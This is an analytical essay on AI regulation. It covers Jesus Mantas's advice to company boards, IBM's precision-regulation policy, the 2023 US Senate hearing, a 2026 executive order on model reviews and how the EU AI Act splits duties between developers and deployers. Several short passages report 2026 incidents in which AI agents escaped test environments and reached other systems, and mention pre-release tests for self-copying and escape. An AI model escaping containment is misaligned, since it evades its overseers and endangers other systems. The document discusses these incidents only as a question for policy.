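# Jesus Mantas on AI regulation, IBM's precision regulation and the EU AI Act

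## What Mantas has said about regulating AI

Jesus Mantas is a retired IBM executive and company director who has written and spoken about how businesses should govern artificial intelligence (AI). IBM, where he worked for 23 years, has argued since 2020 for what it calls precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI that are stricter where the possible harm is greater. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also bases a company's duties on the risk its systems pose. Mantas himself has published little on regulation, and most of it concerns what companies and their directors should do while lawmakers catch up.

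Byrne (2025), in *How does the EU AI Act affect my business?*, describes the Act's "providers" as companies that develop an AI system or a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The term also covers a firm that has a system developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Risk-based regulation means any scheme in which legal duties grow with the harm a system could cause. Self-governance, the subject Mantas has said most about, means the principles, review boards and controls that a company adopts for its own AI without being legally required to.

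### Career

According to Concordia's *Jesus Mantas*, a first-person biography, Mantas began working on AI in 1991, applying neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to speech recognition. At IBM he ran the Latin American consulting business and the outsourcing business, and in 2016 he launched what he calls one of the world's first AI practices at scale. He retired in 2025 as head of a consulting unit that he puts at $10 billion. Biogen's *Jesus B. Mantas* gives $9 billion and DES's *Jesús Mantas*, a conference biography, gives $11 billion, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

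Mantas has been a director of Biogen, an American biotechnology company, since 2019. He was one of the 40 inaugural members of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. In October 2025 the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body for company directors, appointed him to its own board (NACD, 2025). In 2019 the association's magazine published the only article in which Mantas discusses AI law at any length.

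### The 2019 article

That article, NACD Directorship's *Intelligent Approaches to AI* (2019), is a guide for directors, and only about a dozen of its sentences concern law. Mantas signed it as a senior IBM executive and Biogen director, with a note that the views were "strictly his own".

Mantas bases his argument on the difference between AI and ordinary software. A conventional program follows known instructions, whereas an AI system learns and may keep adjusting its responses, so it is not always clear why it reached a particular conclusion. Mantas probably overstates the continuous adjustment, since many commercial systems learn during training and then stay fixed until somebody updates them, but a fixed model can be just as hard to explain.

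Mantas also distinguishes uses of AI by their stakes. A photo app that mislabels a face causes a minor inconvenience, but a biased AI judgement that leads an insurer to reject a claim or a bank to refuse credit has far more severe consequences. For these higher-stakes uses, he writes, a company needs confidence in the data, the training method and the rationale for every conclusion, and a way to verify that the conclusions still match the algorithm's purpose. It should also keep people involved in critical tasks and expect that fault will be hard to assign when several parties have built a system together. The comparison reflects the same intuition as risk-based regulation, that the use matters more than the technique. Mantas, however, uses it to direct boards' attention and does not say that legislators should base a law on it.

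Finally, Mantas argues that AI develops faster than governments can legislate, so companies, overseen by their boards, must "take a leadership role and proactively govern their use of AI" even though governments are passing laws. He is therefore asking for self-governance in addition to law, and nowhere proposes it as a substitute.

For boards that accept the conclusion he offers six themes for discussion:

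- Business strategy: whether anyone has mapped and quantified the opportunities and threats of AI, and what happens if competitors' uses of it succeed.
- Culture: which skills employees lack, and how the company will teach them the ethical use of AI and of the data behind it.
- Reporting and controls: whether management knows of all current and planned uses of AI, and whether these call for new controls.
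- New and emerging risks: whether a documented risk analysis exists, and whether the company has plans for liability and for attempts to fool its algorithms.
- Ethics and trust: whether the company's conduct guidelines carry over into guidelines for AI, and whether it needs an AI ethics advisory board.
- Governance: how board committees should oversee management's internal AI policies and keep abreast of regulation.

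Mantas points to the Spanish bank BBVA as a model because its board has a separate technology and cybersecurity committee made up mostly of independent directors. He notes that audit and risk committees tend to have full agendas already and may lack members with enough technical experience.

Mantas says the most about law under governance, where he tells boards to expect to hear about regulatory issues and notes that many countries were enacting privacy laws. His questions for directors about regulation come under reporting and controls. Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions because they cannot inspect every one. AI can examine them all, which changes the controls a company needs and the skills of the people who run them. Once AI is part of critical processes, controls must also cover the risks of the algorithms, and Mantas expects much of this to depend on "evolving regulation".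 He therefore says directors should ask whether management knows and complies with existing data law, whether it is aware of possible future rules on its industry's use of AI, and how it will keep up as data law changes. These are sensible questions about compliance, and a director could ask them whether the law was strict or lax.

Mantas expected regulators to concentrate on AI decisions that nobody can explain, because such decisions are hard to trust or verify. He also expected AI law to develop much as data protection law had, sometimes country by country. His example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which had led boards to look closely at their companies' compliance.

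Both forecasts have held up reasonably well. Shortly before the AI Act came into force, the business school IESE interviewed Gabriele Mazzini, who it says led the Act's preparation at the European Commission. The requirements he listed include transparency, documentation and human oversight. In April 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future* described boards with operations in the EU, Britain and the United States as facing "three incompatible regulatory regimes", although the school was introducing a course on the subject and had some reason to stress the difficulty. *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025) finds that the Act expands the responsibilities of directors themselves, so its effect on boards has gone beyond closer attention to compliance.

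These predictions were not especially bold, however, since a Commission expert group had already issued ethics guidelines for AI, which Mantas cites. The AI Act also resembles the GDPR only loosely, because the GDPR covers nearly all handling of personal data, while the AI Act sorts systems by risk.

The article's evidence that boards were unready comes from IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, which Mantas once led. The institute surveyed 1,250 executives, more than half of whom believed that AI could improve their companies' ethical decisions. Eight in ten directors considered AI ethics a matter for the board, but only 45% felt fully prepared to oversee it. Mantas does not give the number of directors who answered, and the figures measure directors' confidence, which may have little to do with their competence. The 45% figure also seems a little at odds with the article's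 opening statement that few boardrooms are prepared at all.

### The World Economic Forum toolkit

Mantas mentions in the article that the World Economic Forum would soon publish guidance for directors. The Forum released it on 17 January 2020, a few days before that year's Davos meeting, with the press release *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020). More than 100 companies and technology experts had spent a year on the project. The toolkit's introduction, *Empowering AI Leadership*, sets out modules that match the usual board committees, so that a member of the audit committee can read the audit module alone. It strongly recommends the ethics module to every director. The audit module covers compliance with laws and regulations. No regulator is among the organisations named as creators and contributors, which are mostly companies, including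 IBM, Accenture and BBVA, together with a law firm, a directors' institute and the non-profit AI4All.

In the press release, Mantas says that directors "have a duty to provide oversight" as companies adapt their integrity principles, human-in-the-loop policies and risk management to the spread of algorithms. This is firmer than the article, which mostly suggests questions for directors to consider asking. Mantas does not say where the duty comes from, but general corporate law is a plausible source. *Digital Governance After the AI Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that, under corporate law, boards are expected to govern systems, information flows and the allocation of responsibility, but not to design models. Such a duty is ordinarily owed to the company, so a loan applicant turned down by a biased system usually cannot enforce it and would need to rely on another law.

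It is uncertain how much Mantas contributed to the toolkit. According to *Jesús Mantas*, a speaker biography from Global Data Innovation, he led the Council's "first definition of AI governance in the boardroom", which probably refers to the toolkit. But the toolkit's acknowledgements list Ana Rollán of BBVA as the project lead.

### The argument from pace

As advice to companies, Mantas's argument from the slowness of law seems to me sound.

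A bank that scores loan applicants with AI can harm them today, whatever law a parliament passes in three years, and it can check its own system now. But this is true whether that law is strict or lenient, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

The same premise can support opposite policies. A sceptic about legislation might say that rules written today will work badly for tomorrow's technology, so the law should stay light. Someone more worried about harm might reply that if lawmakers always act too late, they should require approval before release or give a regulator standing powers to revise the rules. Choosing between these positions requires knowing how serious and how reversible the harms are, and how well companies police themselves. Mantas does not address these questions in relation to legislation.

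Law may not have to lag as badly as the argument supposes. Mazzini told IESE that the AI Act relies on standards and stays out of technical detail so that engineers can keep developing new ways to meet its requirements. He accepted that setting boundaries while innovation is under way may constrain it. Somebody also has to write the standards, which moves part of the delay from the legislature to another body. In January 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog still described boards as working while the law was changing.

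Boards can also be slow. When the toolkit came out, the World Economic Forum counted about 29 countries with national AI policies and only a handful of companies that had spoken publicly about having their own. The comparison is rough because a national policy need not be a binding law, but it hardly shows that companies were ahead. Mantas himself said in a Spanish-language press release in May 2022 that industry had made little progress in building AI ethics into its practices (IBM, 2022).

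More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Among Europe's 50 largest companies, 23 disclosed board oversight of AI and 19 disclosed an AI policy, according to researchers cited in Trinity College Dublin's *AI Across the Board*. Some of the others may have had arrangements that they did not publish. Birchall reported in *Bots in the boardroom* (November 2026) that directors were using AI to summarise board papers and rehearse meetings, often without a formal policy. This evidence counts against leaving the matter to companies in the meantime, which Mantas never recommends, but it does not refute the claim that they ought to act early.

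### Mantas and IBM's policy

On 21 January 2020, four days after the toolkit appeared, IBM took a public position on how strict AI law should be. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) wrote *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* for the IBM Policy Lab, and Chris Padilla, the company's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, spoke to the press. According to Fortune (2020), the aim was a consensus on rules perhaps stricter than industry alone would produce, but less strict than governments might impose on their own. Leclerc was still making IBM's case for risk-based regulation in *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM’s Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024), a video from the software industry association BSA.

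Mantas has made no known public statement in English or Spanish on precision regulation or the EU AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence, IBM, and the Future of Work with Jesus Mantas*, a 2018 episode of the podcast Think Bigger, Think Better, covered IBM's response to the risks of AI, but it came out more than a year before IBM published its precision regulation proposals. When he joined the NACD board in 2025, he spoke of "geopolitical, generational and technological disruption" but did not mention AI law.

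As a senior executive, Mantas probably knew of IBM's policy, and his remarks about photo apps and bank loans are compatible with it. This does not show that he wrote the policy or agreed with IBM about how strict the rules should be. Executives who run consulting businesses do not usually draft their employer's positions on legislation, and they seldom contradict them in public, so his silence is only weak evidence of agreement or disagreement.

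Mantas had a commercial interest in the advice he gave. The unit he led helped clients bring AI into their critical operations, and a board persuaded that it was unprepared for AI was a likely customer for that help. This is a reason to examine his argument with some care, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking a credit-scoring system before a law requires it.

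## IBM's precision regulation: rules for uses, not for the technology

IBM addressed its policy to governments, whereas Mantas wrote for company directors. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed the IBM Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels, wrote IBM's January 2020 proposal. They argued that no single set of rules could suit every industry that uses AI, and that a company's duties should depend on its role in building or running a system.

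IBM also had a defensive motive. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reports that Padilla feared governments would react to some future event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation" if industry refused to engage or waited. This motive is a reason to check how much of the proposal would be legally binding on companies, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The five demands

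Hagemann and Leclerc distinguish "providers", which contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, from "owners", which train, control or operate the models in commercial use. One company can be both. An owner is roughly what EU law calls a deployer, except that IBM's owner may also have trained the model. The proposal makes five demands:

1. **A lead AI ethics official.** Providers and owners each appoint someone who answers for the company's internal guidance on AI and for bodies, such as an ethics board, that oversee its risk assessments.
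2. **Different rules for different risks.** Providers and owners both make an initial assessment of a system's potential for harm. They consider its intended use, who will use it, how heavily that person will rely on it and how much it does without human involvement. A cursory check is enough for a low-risk system. A high-risk one needs a detailed assessment, with records that an auditor can examine and that the company keeps for a minimum period.
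3. **Disclosure.** Companies tell consumers and business customers what an AI system is for. They need not reveal source code or trade secrets, and a harmless application may need no disclosure at all. Hagemann and Leclerc do not divide this duty between provider and owner.
4. **Explanation.** A system whose conclusions could seriously affect individuals should be able to show how it reached them. Organisations keep records of the input and training data, and owners and operators give users understandable information about matters such as the system's confidence and its errors.
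5. **Bias testing.** Providers and owners share responsibility for testing a system before sale or deployment and again once it is running. The owner must also keep its use of the system within discrimination, safety, privacy and employment law, and in many cases must go on monitoring it.

Under the fifth demand, a company that skipped the tests would not necessarily break any law, though the existing ban on discrimination would still apply. Hagemann and Leclerc write that good testing does not require "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They would rely on agreed standards, developed with help from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and would give companies that certify to them some protection from liability.

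The second demand also has a weakness, because companies grade their own systems. A firm saves work by rating its product as low-risk. Only high-risk assessments need detailed, auditable records, so an outsider might struggle to discover that a low rating was mistaken.

### The poll

Hagemann and Leclerc cited a poll commissioned by IBM in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation. Morning Consult surveyed 3,259 adults online in the United States and six European countries, including Britain, between 8 and 13 January 2020, according to its report *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020).

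The question asked about technology in general, and respondents had to pick the closer of two descriptions. Precision regulation was "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology". The only alternative, labelled broad regulation, was "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology". Hardly anyone wants to ban an entire technology, so the result was largely predictable. Even so, 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they didn't know or weren't sure. The survey didn't offer licensing or safety tests before release as options, so it didn't measure support for precision regulation against the policies that IBM later opposed.

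In other answers to the poll, 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI. About two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans backed regulations such as risk assessments and bias tests before deployment. The public seems to have wanted more legal regulation of bias testing than Hagemann and Leclerc did.

### One model, two uses

Suppose a company trains a language model that a streaming service and a hospital both pay to use. The streaming service uses the model to suggest films, and the hospital uses it for triage, ranking emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor.

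A bad film suggestion wastes an evening at most, and the viewer can ignore it. Under IBM's proposal, the streaming service could need only a brief assessment and might not have to disclose anything. A bad triage decision could kill someone, and a busy nurse may rely heavily on the ranking. The hospital would therefore need a detailed assessment, disclosure, an explanation for each ranking and repeated tests of whether the model underrates how urgently some groups of patients need care. If the nurse ranked the patients first and used the model only as a check, the process would be less automated and the nurse would rely less on the model, so the hospital could argue for a somewhat lower risk rating.

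This sorting is sensible because a law that imposed the same duties on every use of a language model would either burden the streaming service needlessly or leave the patients poorly protected.

The model, however, is the same in both places. If its training left it bad at understanding patients who describe their symptoms in broken English, the hospital may detect the fault and stop using the model, but it probably cannot retrain it. IBM's 2020 division of duties suited a customer that trained its own model with a supplier's tools, but it fits less well when the supplier trains the model and the customer receives it finished.

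### The wrench and the semiconductor

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, presented precision regulation to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. She told the senators that it was not too late for government to act, while Mantas had told boards to act because AI develops faster than legislation.

*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) compares AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and the rules for each product depend mainly on what it is for. Montgomery argued that Congress should likewise regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for a system that supports credit or housing decisions than for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. She wrote that regulating generative AI, which produces text and images, separately from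 its applications would be "a serious error" and would hold back innovation.

Montgomery's version was firmer than the 2020 proposal. She wanted clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, which would leave companies less room to judge the risk themselves. She said the law should require impact assessments for such uses, including tests for bias. She also wanted developers to disclose how they had built a model, how well it performed and what data they had trained it on. This duty would apply before anyone had settled on a use for the model, so IBM's position in 2023 was not purely about uses.

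The wrench comparison works best for tools that their users can inspect. An aircraft manufacturer can see that a wrench is bent and buy another, but a hospital cannot examine a model's training data in the same way. A model can also have abilities that its developer never noticed, unlike a wrench.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, summarized the policy in three tenets in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, an essay published by Inquirer Business. He argued that governments should regulate the risks of AI rather than algorithms, hold both creators and deployers accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He has urged the Philippine government to take much the same approach, according to Daily Tribune's *IBM urges gov't to craft smart AI regulation*.

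Krishna cites semiconductors as a precedent. Governments have never licensed the invention of a new chip, he writes, and instead regulate when, where and how people use chips. He is right about invention, but US export controls combine rules about use with rules about capability. Since 2022 they have restricted exports of the most powerful chips based on technical performance, destination and buyer.

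Krishna opposes licensing mainly on economic grounds. He argues that it would raise costs, hurt small companies and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use and modify) and entrench a few large firms. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the companies they are meant to regulate. His argument about costs is strongest against licensing every developer, which could severely burden small firms. Most of them would be unaffected if only the few most capable models needed a licence.

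### A model before it has a use

The main objection to precision regulation comes from general-purpose models. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, treat these as models without an intended purpose, which fits poorly with a law that starts from a system's purpose. Senator Mazie Hirono raised the same objection with Montgomery at the 2023 hearing, saying that one tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so regulators would probably need to look at much more than its use.

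According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, two other witnesses wanted the government to examine models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license work on models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman said that he meant the scheme for more powerful future systems and did not think the models of the time required it.

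Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Before offering a system to 100 million people, a developer would have to show outside scientists that the system's benefits exceeded its harms. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it.

Montgomery said she did not think a new agency was necessary. When asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she replied "some of them, potentially, yes". She began to explain that the law must first define the risks, but Senator Lindsey Graham moved on. Her answer was incomplete and given under pressure, so it deserves limited weight, but it is less absolute than Krishna's position.

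She argued that existing regulators could act sooner than a new body. When Senator Chris Coons objected that these regulators lacked money and some of the legal powers they needed, she agreed. Her argument about speed therefore depends on Congress strengthening them, which could also take time.

A month before the hearing, a group of AI researchers and policy specialists had argued in more detail against exempting general-purpose AI from EU law. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published their statement, which more than 50 people and institutions signed. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act applied its main duties to high-risk uses, so it largely spared the developers of models with no fixed use.

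*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) accepts that using AI to screen job applicants is riskier than using it to write poetry, but argues that some faults remain in a model whatever it is used for. The model may produce hate speech, or repeat phone numbers and medical documents memorised during training. Companies that build on the model usually cannot see its training data or the gaps in its testing, so only the original developer can deal with these faults properly. If the law regulates only the final application, the developer can profit from the product while a smaller company carries the responsibility.

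This may be slightly overstated, since a hospital can filter a model's output or choose not to use the model for certain tasks. But filtering doesn't repair the model, and it is wasteful for a thousand customers to work around a defect that the developer could fix.

Montgomery herself stated a principle that supports the experts. In written answers after the hearing, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she said that rules should target the entities "best equipped to remediate problems". That may well be the employer when a hiring procedure is biased, but it is the developer when private data is stored inside a model. The principle therefore implies some duties on models themselves, which the final version of the AI Act does impose.

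Montgomery replied in her testimony for IBM that a risk-based approach covers any application, including unforeseen ones, and holds those who cause harm to account. Her disclosure rule would also give deployers some of the information they lack. This answer is reasonable for faults that show up in use and do limited damage, but it is much weaker for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because one misuse could do great damage before a regulator has classified that use.

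Rules for uses can also miss harm that occurs during testing, before any customer has chosen a use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents of this kind, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and reached other systems. IBM could argue that testing a powerful agent is itself a high-risk use, with the developer as its own deployer. That would bring the incidents within precision regulation, but only by extending it to the development of the technology, which IBM did not want regulated.

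### Krishna and the 2026 model reviews

By May 2026 the US government was reviewing models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Krishna accepted this, provided officials decided within "a few days or a few weeks" and did not build a bureaucracy, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. In the same interview, he also repeated IBM's older position that AI should be regulated by its use, citing banking regulators who treat AI as one more thing to govern in this way.

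The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a standing framework for such reviews. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and agencies may not treat these provisions as authority to require licensing.

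In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) applauded the order the same day. At an Axios event on 3 June, he endorsed "light guardrails" that let the government step in when it has some evidence that something may be too dangerous (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*).

None of this formally contradicts IBM's rejection of licensing. IBM could also fairly call the order targeted, since it concerns one type of harm, cyberattack, and doesn't affect most AI. But officials select the models by what they can do, before any bank or hospital uses them. The order therefore regulates the technology itself, though only a small and dangerous part of it, which is hard to reconcile with Montgomery's warning in 2023 against looking at AI apart from its application.

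The reviews may not be very voluntary either. In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, Krishna called them "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because it is hard to refuse a president and federal agencies could stop buying from a company that declined. He still thought the approach was right. If he is right about the pressure, he has accepted something a little like a licence to sell to the government.

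Krishna's remarks are therefore best understood as an exception to precision regulation for the most dangerous models. That exception is narrow because the order lets officials examine a model but gives them no new power to block its release. The law firm Skadden thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). If that happens, IBM will have to decide whether stepping in includes blocking a release. Even the power to block a release could come too late if an agent breaks out while its developer is still testing it.

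## The EU AI Act and who answers for harm, developer or deployer

The EU AI Act regulates most AI by its intended use, as IBM had asked. It also imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a use for them, which IBM had argued against. For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties and the deployer has fewer. The Act does not settle who must compensate someone the system harms.

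### The tiers

The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. Its next tier covers high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, these include safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical software (Annex I), and systems for sensitive uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, credit and law enforcement (Annex III). Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. The Act adds no new duties for most other systems.

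Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk classification depends on its intended purpose. A streaming service that suggests films with a language model would normally have no new duties, whereas a system that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples. IBM's precision regulation would give the same result.

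Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they do only minor work within a sensitive area. For example, software that translates benefit claims for a human case handler can qualify. The provider must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system.

### What IBM asked for in 2021

In 2021 IBM responded to the Commission's draft of the Act. It welcomed the risk-based approach, the bans and the rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI. IBM probably gave up little by supporting limits on facial recognition, since it had already stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. It also asked for several changes to the draft.

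| IBM's request | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude general-purpose "building block" tools, and software that does not genuinely use AI, from the definition of an AI system | The definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, but has no exception for building-block tools | Partly met |
| Stop treating every human resources application as high-risk | Annex III names particular tasks, such as filtering job applications, and Article 6(3) exempts minor ones | Partly met |
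| Replace the demand for error-free data with vetting to industry standards | Article 10 asks for error-free data only "to the best extent possible" | Mostly met |
| Drop the requirement that users be able to "fully understand" a system | Article 14 says "properly understand" | Mostly met |
| Make whoever turns an existing system into a high-risk one its provider | Article 25 does so | Met |
| State that suppliers of tools and pre-trained models are not providers | Article 25 makes suppliers assist the provider, and Articles 53 and 55 put separate duties on developers of general-purpose models | Mostly refused |
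| Let the Commission write technical specifications only where the standards it has requested prove inadequate | Article 41 also allows this where standards are late | Mostly met |
| Delete the authorities' right to see source code | Article 74 keeps the right as a last resort | Partly met |
| Allow more than 24 months before the high-risk rules apply | Most high-risk rules were to apply after 24 months | Refused, then granted in 2026 |

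IBM did fairly well on this count, but the table cannot show how much influence it had. For example, the requirement for error-free data was impractical, and lawmakers could have dropped it without IBM's help.

The request about suppliers mattered most to IBM commercially. IBM explained that many of its products are general-purpose tools that customers use to train their own systems on their own data. It had a good case for these tools, because a seller cannot know what a bank, for example, will build with them. But the clause IBM proposed also covered suppliers of "pre-trained models and data", and customers often cannot repair faults in those models and data.

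When the European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, IBM (2024) applauded the decision in a press release. Montgomery commended the EU for "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and said that the risk-based approach matched IBM's own commitments. She also offered clients IBM's compliance software, watsonx.governance. In IBM's *AI will change the world—the terms are up to us*, Ana Paula Assis, the company's general manager for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called the Act a "breakthrough".

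The press release did not mention the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Ten months earlier, Montgomery had told the US Senate that it would be a serious error to regulate generative AI separately from its applications, which is roughly how the Act regulates it. IBM, which also had a product to sell to companies that needed to comply, may have judged the law good on the whole or changed its mind about models.

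### Duties on models whatever their use

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are the same whether the customer is a streaming service or a hospital. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of them.

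Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon or of escaping human control. The Act presumes this risk when developers use more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations, to train a model. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

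A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. IBM's Granite models had up to 34 billion parameters in September 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (Friedrich, 2025), a presentation by an IBM executive who works on technical standards. By the compute estimate, a model of this size would cross the threshold only after training on about 49 trillion tokens, so IBM's models probably fell below it.

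The threshold measures the compute used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. A small model trained on the right material might be better at hacking than a much larger one. But a developer can calculate compute before release, while nobody can list all the harmful uses of a general model in advance. The Commission can also change the threshold, include a model below it, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it should be excluded.

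These rules depart clearly from precision regulation, but IBM has chosen to work within them. Friedrich described the company as an early signatory of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. Signing probably committed IBM to less than it would commit a developer of the largest models, because the code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. IBM's signature is good evidence that it accepts the duties in practice, though not as strong a sign that it thinks the EU was right to impose them.

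The Act generally exempts research and development before a model's release, so its rules on models may do less to prevent harm from an agent that escapes during testing than from one that a customer misuses.

### A bank buys a biased credit-scoring system

In his 2019 article in NACD Directorship, Mantas observed that AI makes it harder to decide who is at fault. The developer is clearly responsible when a bug causes ordinary software to fail, but when an AI system fails, the fault may lie with the data, the process used to teach the system or the people who trained it.

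Mantas used loans to illustrate the problem. If the training data contain few approvals for applicants in a certain age group, the system infers a rule from that correlation and marks down everyone of that age. He added that perfectly balanced data would not prevent this if a few people trained the system and passed on their own prejudices.

Mantas did not say who should be legally responsible for the result. The Act largely avoids his question by assigning duties in advance according to each company's role. Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, which uses it to decide on mortgages. Credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III.

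Article 16, whose text appears in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems*, makes the software company responsible for the system's compliance before sale. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company must:

- identify and reduce the risks to applicants, and achieve appropriate accuracy (Articles 9 and 15);
- examine the training data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and try to prevent and correct them (Article 10);
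- keep technical documentation and build the system so that it records its own operation (Articles 11 and 12);
- give the bank instructions that cover the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and design it so that people can oversee it (Articles 13 and 14);
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system (Articles 43 and 47 to 49);
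- monitor the system after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents (Articles 20, 72 and 73).

Article 10 applies directly to the age bias Mantas described. Testing for it should be legally simpler than testing for racial bias, because EU data protection law does not treat age as a special category of data that needs extra protection.

The bank's duties are lighter. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the article's full text, and two related articles, it must:

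- follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it (Article 26(1) and (2));
- make sure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them (Article 26(4));
- monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that applicants' rights are at risk, inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it (Article 26(5));
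- keep the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires (Article 26(6));
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system (Article 26(11));
- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results (Article 27);
- explain the system's role in a decision to an affected applicant who asks (Article 86).

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplication, but a bank whose controls are designed mainly to catch bad loans could fail to notice when the AI system refuses creditworthy applicants.

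In this example, the software company is responsible under Article 10 for biased training data, and it would struggle to avoid that responsibility by blaming the trainers it chose. If the bank left pension income out of the data it entered, making retired applicants look poorer than they were, the bank would be at fault under Article 26(4). Sometimes both companies will have contributed to the harm, and the difficulty Mantas described will still apply.

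The roles are less clear when a lender buys credit scores rather than the system that produces them. In the Commission's examples, a credit agency can be the deployer while a lender uses its scores to make decisions. The agency's system is still high-risk, but the lender that refuses the applicant may not be a deployer.

### When the bank becomes the provider

The bank can take on the software company's duties by changing what it bought. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which incorporates amendments made in July 2026, sets out three ways for this to happen:

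- It puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently (Article 25(1)(a)).
- It makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b)).
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office chatbot to score loan applicants (Article 25(1)(c)).

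Retraining the system on the bank's own customer data does not always count as a substantial modification. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a change counts only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A bank that retrains within limits set by the software company can therefore remain a deployer.

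Once the bank becomes the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that this cooperation includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing where relevant.

The software company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. This is fair to a chatbot company that never intended its product to assess borrowers. A bank that ignores the warning would have to prove that the system complies, even though it may be unable to examine it, so it should probably buy a different product.

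### Can the bank answer for a model it cannot inspect?

Krishna has called for governments to hold both the creators and the deployers of AI accountable. A company can be accountable to a regulator without owing damages to a victim, so his call does not establish who is liable for harm. In 2021, IBM asked for suppliers of pre-trained models to be excluded from the provider's duties. That request is compatible with Krishna's call only if those suppliers are accountable in some other way, such as under their contracts with customers or the general law on defective products.

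In 2023, AI researchers objected to purely use-based rules on the grounds that customers usually cannot see a model's training data. That objection also applies to the bank, which has never seen the old loan records or met the people who trained the system.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. The companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but struggled to assign responsibilities between suppliers and customers. Concerns included gaps in responsibility and the transfer of liability. The sample was small, and the researchers selected it for variety, so it cannot show how common these problems are. The interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied.

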